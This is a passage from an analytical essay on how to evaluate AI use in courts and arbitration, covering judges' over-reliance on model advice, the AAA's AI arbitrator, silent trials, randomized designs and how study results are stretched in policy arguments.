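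The same method can't show how the tool would do on its own, because the tool would release some people whom judges in both groups detained. Researchers have to estimate what those people would have done, for example from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. The estimate can be wrong if the judge knew something that wasn't in the data. A defendant who threatened a witness in the courtroom may have the same age, charge and record as one who did not.

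Trials can also change the behavior they measure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to a score as she sees it in more of her cases. If judges behave this way, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will underestimate its influence in a court that uses it in every case. Judges' response to the score may also weaken over time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it did in the first trial.

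### Why judges might rely more on a language model

Risk scores influence judges only weakly, but language models may influence them more, because a model supplies an argument rather than a number that a judge can easily set aside. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that a model sounds equally confident on every subject. A judge who knows contract law but not medicine will find it hard to tell from the tone which of two answers to trust more.

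*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on automation that distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If a model's summary of the cyclist's file leaves out the old clinic note, a judge who checks every sentence of the summary will find nothing wrong and still award too much. The formula measures only whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish these errors, even though they need different remedies. Checking the model's statements can catch errors of commission, but the judge has to look through the file itself to catch errors of omission.

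Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A judge can easily check a model's claim that a filing was late if it links to the stamped filing date, but to check its claim that a witness is unreliable, she has to reread the testimony and form her own view. JudgeGPT's footnotes help with the first kind of check because she can open a cited ruling, but they don't show whether the search missed a contrary one.

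How a program presents its answers also matters. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, criticize ordinary chat windows for showing one answer and hiding how much the answers vary. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. A sentence proposed by a chatbot could have a similar effect, even on a judge who intends to disregard it. They recommend programs that display several answers side by side, and programs that highlight a document's important passages instead of replacing it with a summary. The reasons for these proposals are plausible, but courts would need to test whether they improve decisions.

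A simpler measure is to have judges decide before they see the advice, which has reduced over-reliance in other settings. What they then ask the model for also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, where judges reached a decision and then prompted a model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judges' decisions, so the judges could easily overlook errors in those arguments. Deciding first kept the judges from being led by the model, but asking it to justify their decisions meant they lost the chance that it would correct them.

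The targeted training in Pakistan seems to have encouraged a similar pattern. Mehmood and colleagues regard it as a sign that judges kept control, and it is clearly better than asking a chatbot who should win. But writing the reasons can show a judge that her decision doesn't hold up, and she may never find out if a model can write a persuasive opinion for either side. She could instead ask it for the strongest case against her decision, or have it decide the case without knowing hers.

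Judges may also consult a model in the cases where it is least dependable. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT about the trampoline after dictionaries did not settle the question. Nielsen and colleagues suspect this will be common, because a judge who already knows the answer has little reason to ask. Suppose a model is right in 90% of all cases but only 65% of hard ones, and the judge uses it only for the hard ones. If *r* is still 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, her accuracy in those cases is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 70%, compared with 77% if she used it for every case.

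### A human makes the final decision

Courts and legislators often rely on human review to make AI acceptable. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. But a judge with a long list of cases may be aware of this tendency and still have no time to check the output.

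Human review makes decisions more accurate than the model alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. In the formula's terms, (1 − *a*) × *c* must be greater than *a* × (1 − *r*). This becomes harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to reject by mistake. The table shows how often a reviewer who corrects half of the model's errors could reject correct answers before her review lowered accuracy.

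| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Highest tolerable rate of rejecting correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 21% |
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

Few reviewers would meet the standard in the last row. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. A court can't easily identify those judges, especially in disputes where no later event reveals who was right.

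The case for human review is strongest when the judge has information the model lacks. For example, a judge who has questioned the tenant may learn that the landlord gave the tenant a false deadline that isn't in the file. The case is weakest when the reviewer sees only what the model saw and has less time to read it, as a Nevada referee would with five minutes for each claim.

Some reasons for human review don't depend on accuracy. A named judge can answer for the decision, and many people believe that litigants are owed a decision by a human. But these reasons apply only if the judge actually decides. If she approves every recommendation, *r* is 1, *c* is 0, and her accuracy is the same as the model's. By signing, she would be telling the losing party that a human had decided the case when, in practice, the model had.

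A court could measure *r* and *c* for its own judges by taking closed cases with reliable answer keys, attaching a correct recommendation to some files and a deliberately wrong one to others, and recording which ones the judges accept. Because the cases are closed, the planted errors would not harm any litigant. About 100 wrong recommendations would be enough to estimate *c* to within roughly ten percentage points. Without planting errors, the court would need about 1,000 ordinary cases to collect that many from a model that is right 90% of the time.

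The judges should work at their normal pace and see the planted errors only occasionally, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them. The court should also repeat the test after the judges have used the model for a year, since a long run of good advice may make them less careful.

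## Systems already in use

Courts and arbitrators already use models in live cases, so researchers can study some of the effects without running an experiment. Live use includes much that experiments leave out, such as complete files, parties with money at stake, and users who form habits over months. But usually nobody decides the same case without the model for comparison, and there are no known correct answers to check the decisions against. The body that runs the system also chooses which figures to publish.

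### What federal judges report

Some judges consult a model on their own initiative. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to 502 US federal judges chosen at random from 1,738 (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

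Those two judges were 1.8% of the 110 who answered the question. Even if the judges who replied were typical, the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6.4%, or between about 4 and 110 of the 1,738 judges. Judges who let a model decide cases may also be less willing to answer a survey about it. If one in twenty of the 390 who did not reply let a model decide cases, the share in the whole sample would be about 4%. But the survey did not define "make decisions", so the two judges may have meant something other than deciding cases.

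Some of the survey answers were inconsistent. Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools in their work, three of them weekly, but ticked "I don't use AI in my work" on another question. Some judges did not know whether their staff used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than to overreport it.

Records of what judges typed, like those from the JudgeGPT trial, are better evidence than a survey, which could easily miss judges who ask a tool to choose the outcome.

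### An arbitrator that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a private body that administers disputes when the parties have agreed to use an arbitrator instead of a court. In November 2025, it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. These disputes resemble vignettes in some ways, and no one has to assess a live witness. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA's model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated awards (arbitrators' decisions).

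Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, and the case goes ahead only if the other side agrees to use the system. The parties take turns submitting arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn. The software summarizes these submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The software also selects a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The final award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

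Under these rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) nevertheless maintains on its web page *AI Arbitrator* that only the human decides the case. Whether that is true in practice depends on how thoroughly the human checks the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on this. The $2,500 fee covers the arbitrator's pay and the AAA's administration. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the entire fee would pay for just over six hours of work.

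The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator is 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. It published the same figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), and attributed them to "early testing". According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The figures therefore probably still come from tests, although the AAA now calls them "early results" on its web page. The page doesn't give the number of cases or any measure of whether the awards were right, and no later count of awards seems to be public.

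The AAA can easily report speed and cost because its records show when a case began and what the parties paid, but those records don't show whether the award was right. The AAA would learn little about wrong awards from complaints. After an award, a party can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and US courts seldom overturn an award for a legal error. The parties also never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the main issues, so a builder who loses $3,000 because the software misread a clause may not notice the mistake. Even if he does, he may decide that trying to recover $3,000 is not worth a lawyer's fee.

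The AAA could publish more useful figures from data its procedure already generates. For example, it could report how often parties correct the AI's summaries of their own submissions. This would directly measure one kind of error, as judged by people who know the material well and have a reason to check the summaries.

It could also report how often arbitrators change the draft award, but that figure is harder to interpret. The table shows three situations in which arbitrators change 5% of drafts, assuming that every change turns a wrong draft into a correct one.

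| Drafts that are right | Wrong drafts that arbitrators correct | Drafts changed | Final awards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All | 5% | 100% |
| 90% | Half | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | A quarter | 5% | 85% |

A low rate of changes could mean that the software is excellent or that the arbitrators are barely checking it.

### Parties who agree to use the system

Once the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has enough live cases from its AI arbitrator, comparing them with its ordinary arbitrations will be misleading, because the parties chose the procedure. *The AI Arbitrator*, an AAA opinion piece from May 2026, predicts that the cases will be relatively small and straightforward for this reason. A party that benefits from delay can also refuse the procedure.

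Suppose simple disputes take 100 days and complicated ones take 200 days under either procedure. If 90% of the disputes in the AI system are simple, they will take 110 days on average. If half of the ordinary arbitrations are simple, they will take 150 days on average. The AI system would appear to reduce the average time by 27%, even though it had not shortened any case.

The AAA could partly correct for this by looking at cases where the claimant chose the AI system and the other side refused. Many of those cases move to an ordinary AAA procedure, so the AAA knows how long they take. They would be a better comparison group than all ordinary arbitrations, although the refusal may be a sign of a difficult dispute.

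### A lawsuit over an alleged AI ruling

If a judge leaves a whole decision to a model, the public may never find out. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade* alleged that a state judge had left her decision in his case entirely to AI. A federal judge in Nevada, Gloria Navarro, held that judicial immunity protected the state judge from the lawsuit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (August 2026).

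Judicial immunity generally prevents people from suing judges over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling without human judgment was not a judicial act and was outside the judge's jurisdiction. Navarro rejected both arguments. Deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job, and immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how well the judge performed it.

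The ruling did not determine whether the judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed her to. The allegation therefore remains unproven, and it became public only because Phillips sued. Judges need immunity because they could hardly do their work if every losing party could sue them, but it also lets a court dismiss such a claim without finding out how the judge reached her decision.

Litigation can also reveal arbitrators' use of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs like invented citations. The known cases are probably the careless ones. If models invent fewer citations, courts may discover fewer cases even as more decision-makers rely on AI.

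### Silent trials

A court could learn much more from a silent trial, in which a model decides real cases without affecting the outcomes. When a case is ready for decision, the model receives the same file as the judge and produces a ruling that the researchers keep sealed. The judge decides as usual, and the researchers then compare the two rulings. Hospitals test some diagnostic software this way before doctors rely on it. The model cannot have seen the judges' rulings in training, because the cases are still undecided, and the court can include every eligible case instead of only those whose parties consent.

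The comparison should not assume that the judge's ruling is correct. Suppose the judge and the model disagree in 100 of 1,000 cases, each with two possible outcomes. An independent panel reads all 100 and sides with the judge in 60 and the model in 40. It also reads a random sample of 100 of the 900 cases in which they agreed, and concludes that both were wrong in three. That suggests about 27 shared errors in the 900 cases. The estimated error rate is then 8.7% for the model (60 + 27 errors) and 6.7% for the judge (40 + 27).

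The estimate of shared errors is rough, since finding three in a sample of 100 is consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 77 in the 900 cases. But shared errors add equally to both totals, so they do not change the gap of 20 errors between the judge and the model. A court that only wants to know which is more accurate can therefore have the panel read only the cases where the two disagree.

Researchers can also run models on existing disputes, which is quicker. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment on which model to use as an arbitrator. The experiment used disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Private disputes like these are less likely than published judgments to be in the models' training data.

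Confidentiality is an obstacle to silent trials, because court files contain medical records, trade secrets and information about people who are not parties. The court may need legal authority to give the files to a model, and would have to prevent the supplier from keeping them. It would also have to decide in advance who may see the model's sealed rulings. For example, a tenant who lost before the judge but won before the model would want to use the model's ruling on appeal. In a criminal case, researchers who found strong evidence of a wrongful conviction could not ethically stay silent.

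A silent trial also can't show how judges would respond to the model's advice, or whether parties would write their submissions differently if they knew a model would read them.

### Assigning cases at random

A court could measure how a system changes how long cases take, what they cost or how satisfied the parties are by randomly assigning eligible cases to the new procedure or the ordinary one. If it assigns cases only after both sides have agreed to accept either procedure, the people in the two groups will be similar, but the results will apply only to people willing to take part.

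Many courts already assign cases to judges at random, and the choice of judge can matter a great deal. This weakens the objection that two tenants with the same claim should not get different procedures by lottery. A stronger objection is that people may not freely consent. A customer who accepted a company's standard contract may not have made a real choice, and a defendant in jail may agree to whatever offers the earliest hearing. The court may also need legislation before it can vary its procedure for an experiment.

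The AAA could randomize an incentive instead of assigning parties to a procedure. For example, it could waive the $2,500 fee in a randomly chosen half of eligible disputes and let the parties decide as usual. Suppose 40% of the disputes with the waiver use the AI system, compared with 10% of the others, and disputes with the waiver, whether or not they use the system, finish six days sooner on average. The waiver raised use by 30 percentage points, so the estimated average saving is 6 / 0.30, or 20 days, among disputes that used the system because of the waiver. This assumes that the waiver affects the length of a dispute only by changing which procedure the parties use.

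Neither kind of lottery shows whether the decisions were right. For that, someone has to read the cases.

### Having a panel decide cases again

In a blind re-decision, researchers draw a random sample of closed cases and remove the result, the reasons and any sign that a model was involved. A panel of experienced judges or arbitrators then decides each case from the original file. Because the sample is random, it can include cases with errors that nobody noticed or thought worth contesting.

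If the panel disagreed with 5% of 300 decisions, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. If three panelists each spent four hours on every case, the review would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Researchers comparing two procedures would need about 1,050 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between disagreement rates of 5% and 8%.

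Some disagreements would come from random variation in the panel's own decisions, so a second panel should decide part of the sample. The panels would also be at a disadvantage in cases with live witnesses, whom they could not see or question. That matters less for the AAA's documents-only disputes, so they suit this design well.

The AAA promises in its rules to keep cases confidential, so the parties would probably have to agree to the review beforehand. They would also need to know what happens if the panel thinks the wrong side won. The current rules do not let the arbitrator revisit the decision, and people need to rely on a final award. The panel could review the draft before the arbitrator issues the award, but this would delay the case. Judges may also see outside reviews of their rulings as a threat to their independence. France has made it a crime to reuse judges' names from published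 decisions to analyze or compare how they decide.

### Publishing known errors

A public error log would list each confirmed mistake with the model version, how someone discovered it and what the operator did about it. Other courts that use the same model could then check their own cases for the same mistake.

The entries would have to leave out details that identify the parties, which is difficult in unusual disputes. Operators may also fear that a log will encourage lawsuits or attempts to reopen old cases. The AAA has less reason to worry about lawsuits, because parties who use its AI system agree not to hold it liable, but a log could still damage its reputation. A partial solution exists in US aviation, where pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a NASA program that publishes the reports without names.

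A log does little to help readers compare systems unless they know how hard each operator looked for errors. An operator that reviews 300 random awards and finds 15 mistakes will look worse than one that waits for complaints and receives two. Each log should state how many cases the system handled, how many of them the operator checked and how the operator chose which to check.

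## How the findings are used in policy arguments

Most people who help decide whether courts may use models will never read the experiments. They hear about them from newspaper columns, lectures or official reports, which often use the results to support conclusions that the experiments did not test.

### Opposite conclusions from the same study

In March 2025, the columnist Jason Willick wrote in the Washington Post about the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran had given to GPT-4o. According to an extract in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, he thought the result highlighted "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", or perhaps both. This is a fair account of the evidence, because the experiment does not establish which decision was correct. People can cite the result as evidence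 that judges are lawless or that models lack judgment, depending on whether they want judges to keep strictly to the law or value discretion, but the experiment does not show how judges ought to decide.

Posner and Saran's own view in *Judge AI* is closer to the second. *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, a 2025 article for bankruptcy lawyers by Norton and Rapoport, quotes their claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Judges do have that ability, but the experiment is poor evidence that they use it well, since the judges in it favored the more likeable defendant in a war crimes case.

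In the other passage, they reason that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. Posner returned to this argument in his Ryerson Lecture at the University of Chicago in April 2026. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School. But GPT-4o resembled the students only in how it responded to precedent and to sympathy. Students would make poor judges largely for other reasons, such as never having run a trial or questioned a witness, so the resemblance doesn't show that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals.

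Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a way of deciding that fits neither reading of the study. If the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." But she may announce the ruling in court instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote urging the appeals court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that they might do better to settle. An experiment that recorded only who won would not distinguish her from a strict formalist. But this is her own account of how she decides, and such accounts may be incomplete. The judges in the war crimes appeal didn't mention the defendant's character in their reasons.

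Posner doubts that AI will displace judges, but his reasons come mostly from outside the experiments. He points out that courts belong to a hierarchy, deal with other courts and respond to political and social pressure, none of which applies to a model deciding a single file. He also describes a "paradox of the official story", in which models learn from published opinions that differ from how judges really decide. The war crimes appeal supports this claim about judges, but it doesn't show whether a model should learn to imitate what the opinions leave out.

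### Backlog, cost and access to justice

The case for more automation is most persuasive when it starts from what courts fail to do now. One example is a dispute between two brothers over a house in Lahore. According to the High Court of Sindh's *Fortnightly Bench Update* (2025), one brother rented the house to the other for 35,000 rupees a month, the rent stopped in July 2016, and the owner began eviction proceedings in 2018. The Supreme Court of Pakistan ruled for him in March 2025. If his brother had paid nothing since the rent stopped, the unpaid rent had reached about 3.6 million rupees by then. Justice Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the judgment, used the case to recommend AI to reduce delays and make rulings more uniform.

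Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, according to Mehmood and colleagues. Its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024.

Many disputes never reach a court. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49% of people had experienced a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice. For some of those who did not seek advice, the alternative to a model's decision may be no decision, so even a model that makes more mistakes than a judge could leave them better off.

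The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make a similar argument about cost. *Generative Misinterpretation* reports that they think models interpret contracts well enough for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. Adam Unikowsky, the lawyer who gave Claude the Supreme Court briefs, goes further and has models write whole judicial opinions.

The experiments best support the argument that language models would make decisions more consistent. Katz and Zamir found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's, though a court would have to keep the model version and prompt the same. The evidence that models would reduce backlogs is weaker, because the JudgeGPT trial estimated the gain in resolved cases from a non-random comparison of districts.

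A tool like JudgeGPT helps mainly with research and writing, which took the judges in the trial about 16 hours a week, but hearings and the recording of evidence also delay cases. The owner of the Lahore house had to go through four courts, and faster drafting would not have reduced that number.

The access argument holds only if people who now get no help could use the system. Satterthwaite notes that about a third of the world's population has no internet access, and that these are often the people whose legal problems go unsolved. Some governments told her they had switched off legal chatbots because too few people used them.

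### Formalism, instability and unaccountable error

Opponents of automation also draw on the experiments. Posner objects that models are too formalist. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object in *Generative Misinterpretation* that small changes to a prompt can reverse an answer. Experiments on models from 2024 and 2025 gave good evidence for both objections, but both depend on the model version. The leading models in *JusticeAxis* were rarely too rigid, and later models may also prove less sensitive to wording. An argument against automation that relies only on these findings may therefore not hold for the next release.

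The objection about accountability would still apply if models were more accurate. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that automated decisions may be so opaque that nobody can contest them. One of her examples is from Poland, where software assigns cases to judges. In a single draw, it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. The authorities had not published the source code, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was chance, a fault or manipulation. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling. The Pakistani judgment recommends software for the same task and, according to the High Court of Sindh, cites China, Kazakhstan and Slovakia as places where such software has made courts more transparent and impartial.

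Satterthwaite also repeats UNESCO's warning that if judges come to accept a system's answers by default, they may write their reasons to justify departing from the system instead of to explain the decision. The losing party would then learn only why the judge disagreed with the system, and would learn nothing if the judge agreed with it.

Human judges can hide their reasons too, as those in the war crimes appeal did. A court that stored the model version, the prompt and every run could make a model's ruling easier to re-examine than a judge's. The accountability objection is therefore strongest against secret or proprietary systems and weaker against systems that the parties can test.

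### What official rules rest on

Official rules about who decides a case are based mostly on principle. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before Posner and Saran published their first experiment. Under its preamble, AI may support judges, but humans must make the final decision. Satterthwaite's argument for a right to a human judge also doesn't rely on accuracy figures.

The Pakistani judgment takes the same approach. It calls delegating core judicial functions to AI a "dereliction of judicial duty" and misconduct, according to extracts in 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can't substitute judge's decision-making*. The court reasons that justice requires empathy, and that people accept a ruling because they believe a fellow human has listened to them. Jamali (2025), a Pakistani civil judge, argues in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* that the law already requires human reasoning. He cites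 the criminal procedure code of 1898, which requires the presiding officer to write or dictate each judgment and sign it.

These positions don't depend on how often models are right, so no test score could refute them. But the same documents also make factual claims, which can go out of date. Satterthwaite reports that some judges told her that AI cannot reason. She also cites a study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated (produced false information) between 17% and 33% of the time. Better tools would weaken the case for caution in legal research but would not affect the argument for a human judge.

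Official documents also cited the JudgeGPT trial while it was still running. The judgment of March 2025 states that "approximately 1500 judges" were using the tool, but only 692 people used it that month. The judgment's figure is close to the 1,559 judges enrolled in the trial, 182 of whom were in the control group and had no access to the tool. Justice Shah was himself involved in the project, and Mehmood and colleagues thank him for his guidance and support in developing and introducing JudgeGPT.

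Four months later, Satterthwaite called the trial important in her report and cited its entry in a public registry of experiments. Mehmood and colleagues opened their 2026 paper with her statement that such studies could "objectively demonstrate" AI's effect on productivity and the quality of rulings. They left out her next sentence, where she says the studies could also reveal unexpected risks. They also quoted the judgment's description of JudgeGPT as tailored to Pakistani law. Both the court and Satterthwaite were writing before the trial had finished, so neither was endorsing its results, although a reader could easily take the quotations as independent endorsements.

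The trial's records would have been more useful to the court for showing how often judges asked JudgeGPT to decide or reason for them. Some of those requests come close to what the judgment calls misconduct, so a court needs this kind of evidence to enforce its rule, even if the rule itself rests on principle. The court sent its ruling to two national bodies to help them prepare guidelines, Dawn reports. Pakistan now has national guidelines from 2026 that set out permitted judicial uses of AI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford.

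### Asking a model what a word means

Judge Newsom's proposal concerns a much smaller task than deciding a case. In his opinion in the trampoline case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), he suggested that textualists, the judges who look for a text's ordinary meaning, should consider whether models might help them. Ordinary meaning is what the words conveyed to reasonable people when the text was written.

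Textualists often consult dictionaries, which leaves them room to choose between definitions. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a Florida judge who struck down a federal mask rule in 2022 after choosing between two dictionary meanings of "sanitation". Two later analyses of the word reached the opposite conclusion.

Newsom argues that models have learned from everyday language, that anyone can use them, and that they are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documents the research. He wants judges to use them as "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit". The tests with reworded questions weaken his point about manipulation, and documentation would help only if it included the questions that the judge tried and dropped.

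Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein set two conditions for using a language model's answers about what words mean. The method must give reliable results, and it must measure what it claims to measure. They illustrate the second condition with a survey that asks buyers of breakfast cereal for the temperature of the sun. With enough respondents, the average would be very stable, but it would measure what people believe about the sun rather than its temperature. Similarly, a model might say every time that a trampoline is landscaping, although most English speakers would not use the word that way.

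Researchers can check for that mismatch by surveying people. Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that models could match ordinary speakers closely, but they still object because, in their view, deciding what a law covers unavoidably involves value judgments, and taking the answer from a crowd does not make it democratic.

This objection is strong when a judge interprets a statute, because voters elect legislators to make such choices. It is weaker in Snell's case, which concerned a private insurance contract, because a large part of the legal question there is how an ordinary customer would understand "landscaping."

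Snell lost the appeal because his insurance application stated that his work did not include building recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. He would have lost whatever "landscaping" means. Asking a chatbot about the word would not have revealed the statement in the application, which a judge had to find by reading the file.

### Conclusions that go further than the studies

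Some arguments generalize from one type of case to all law. In the bankruptcy article written with Norton, Rapoport says that generative AI seems "pretty good at applying legal precedents to new facts". The study they discuss tested GPT-4o on one appeal with one precedent. On appeals that had divided real judges, the same model did about as well as guessing.

Some arguments about ordinary meaning treat models' agreement with people as evidence that the models are correct. Pruss and Allen describe research in which models' answers about what counts as a vehicle correlated with those of 2,800 English speakers. Based on such results, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi wrote in 2024 that models "hold considerable promise as a way to quickly provide objective answers to legal problems". The survey is a good standard for checking whether models know how people use the word, but it doesn't settle how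 a judge should rule. Most people might call an ambulance a vehicle, and a judge could still rightly let one into a park that bans vehicles to collect an injured child. Choi's later test with paraphrased questions gave further reason for caution.

The blog post that Claude wrote about *Judge AI* recommends that AI assist judges. This may be sensible, but GPT-4o decided the appeal by itself, so the experiment can't show how judges would have used its advice. Claude suggested using models in cases that call for strict application of rules. Posner and Saran's one reservation, added in brackets, is that they doubt there are many such cases.

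Norton and Rapoport also generalize **from an old system to "AI"**. They write that a study by the company LawGeex showed generative AI outperforming lawyers at reviewing confidentiality agreements, with 94% accuracy against 85%. Their source dates from 2018, about four years before ChatGPT appeared, so the result is almost no evidence about GPT-4o. People make the same mistake in the other direction when they cite GPT-4o's failures as failures of AI in general.

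Critics can also go too far by treating a flaw in a study as proof that models cannot judge. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, makes a good case that supporters have not shown their methods to be reliable. But it also describes a model's interpretation in its current form as "an attractive facade with nothing behind it", which is a much stronger claim. If an answer changes with the prompt, that is a reason to distrust it. It doesn't establish that a newer model would be equally unstable, or that a court could not get a dependable answer by asking in several ways and rejecting any result that changes. Researchers can test both possibilities.
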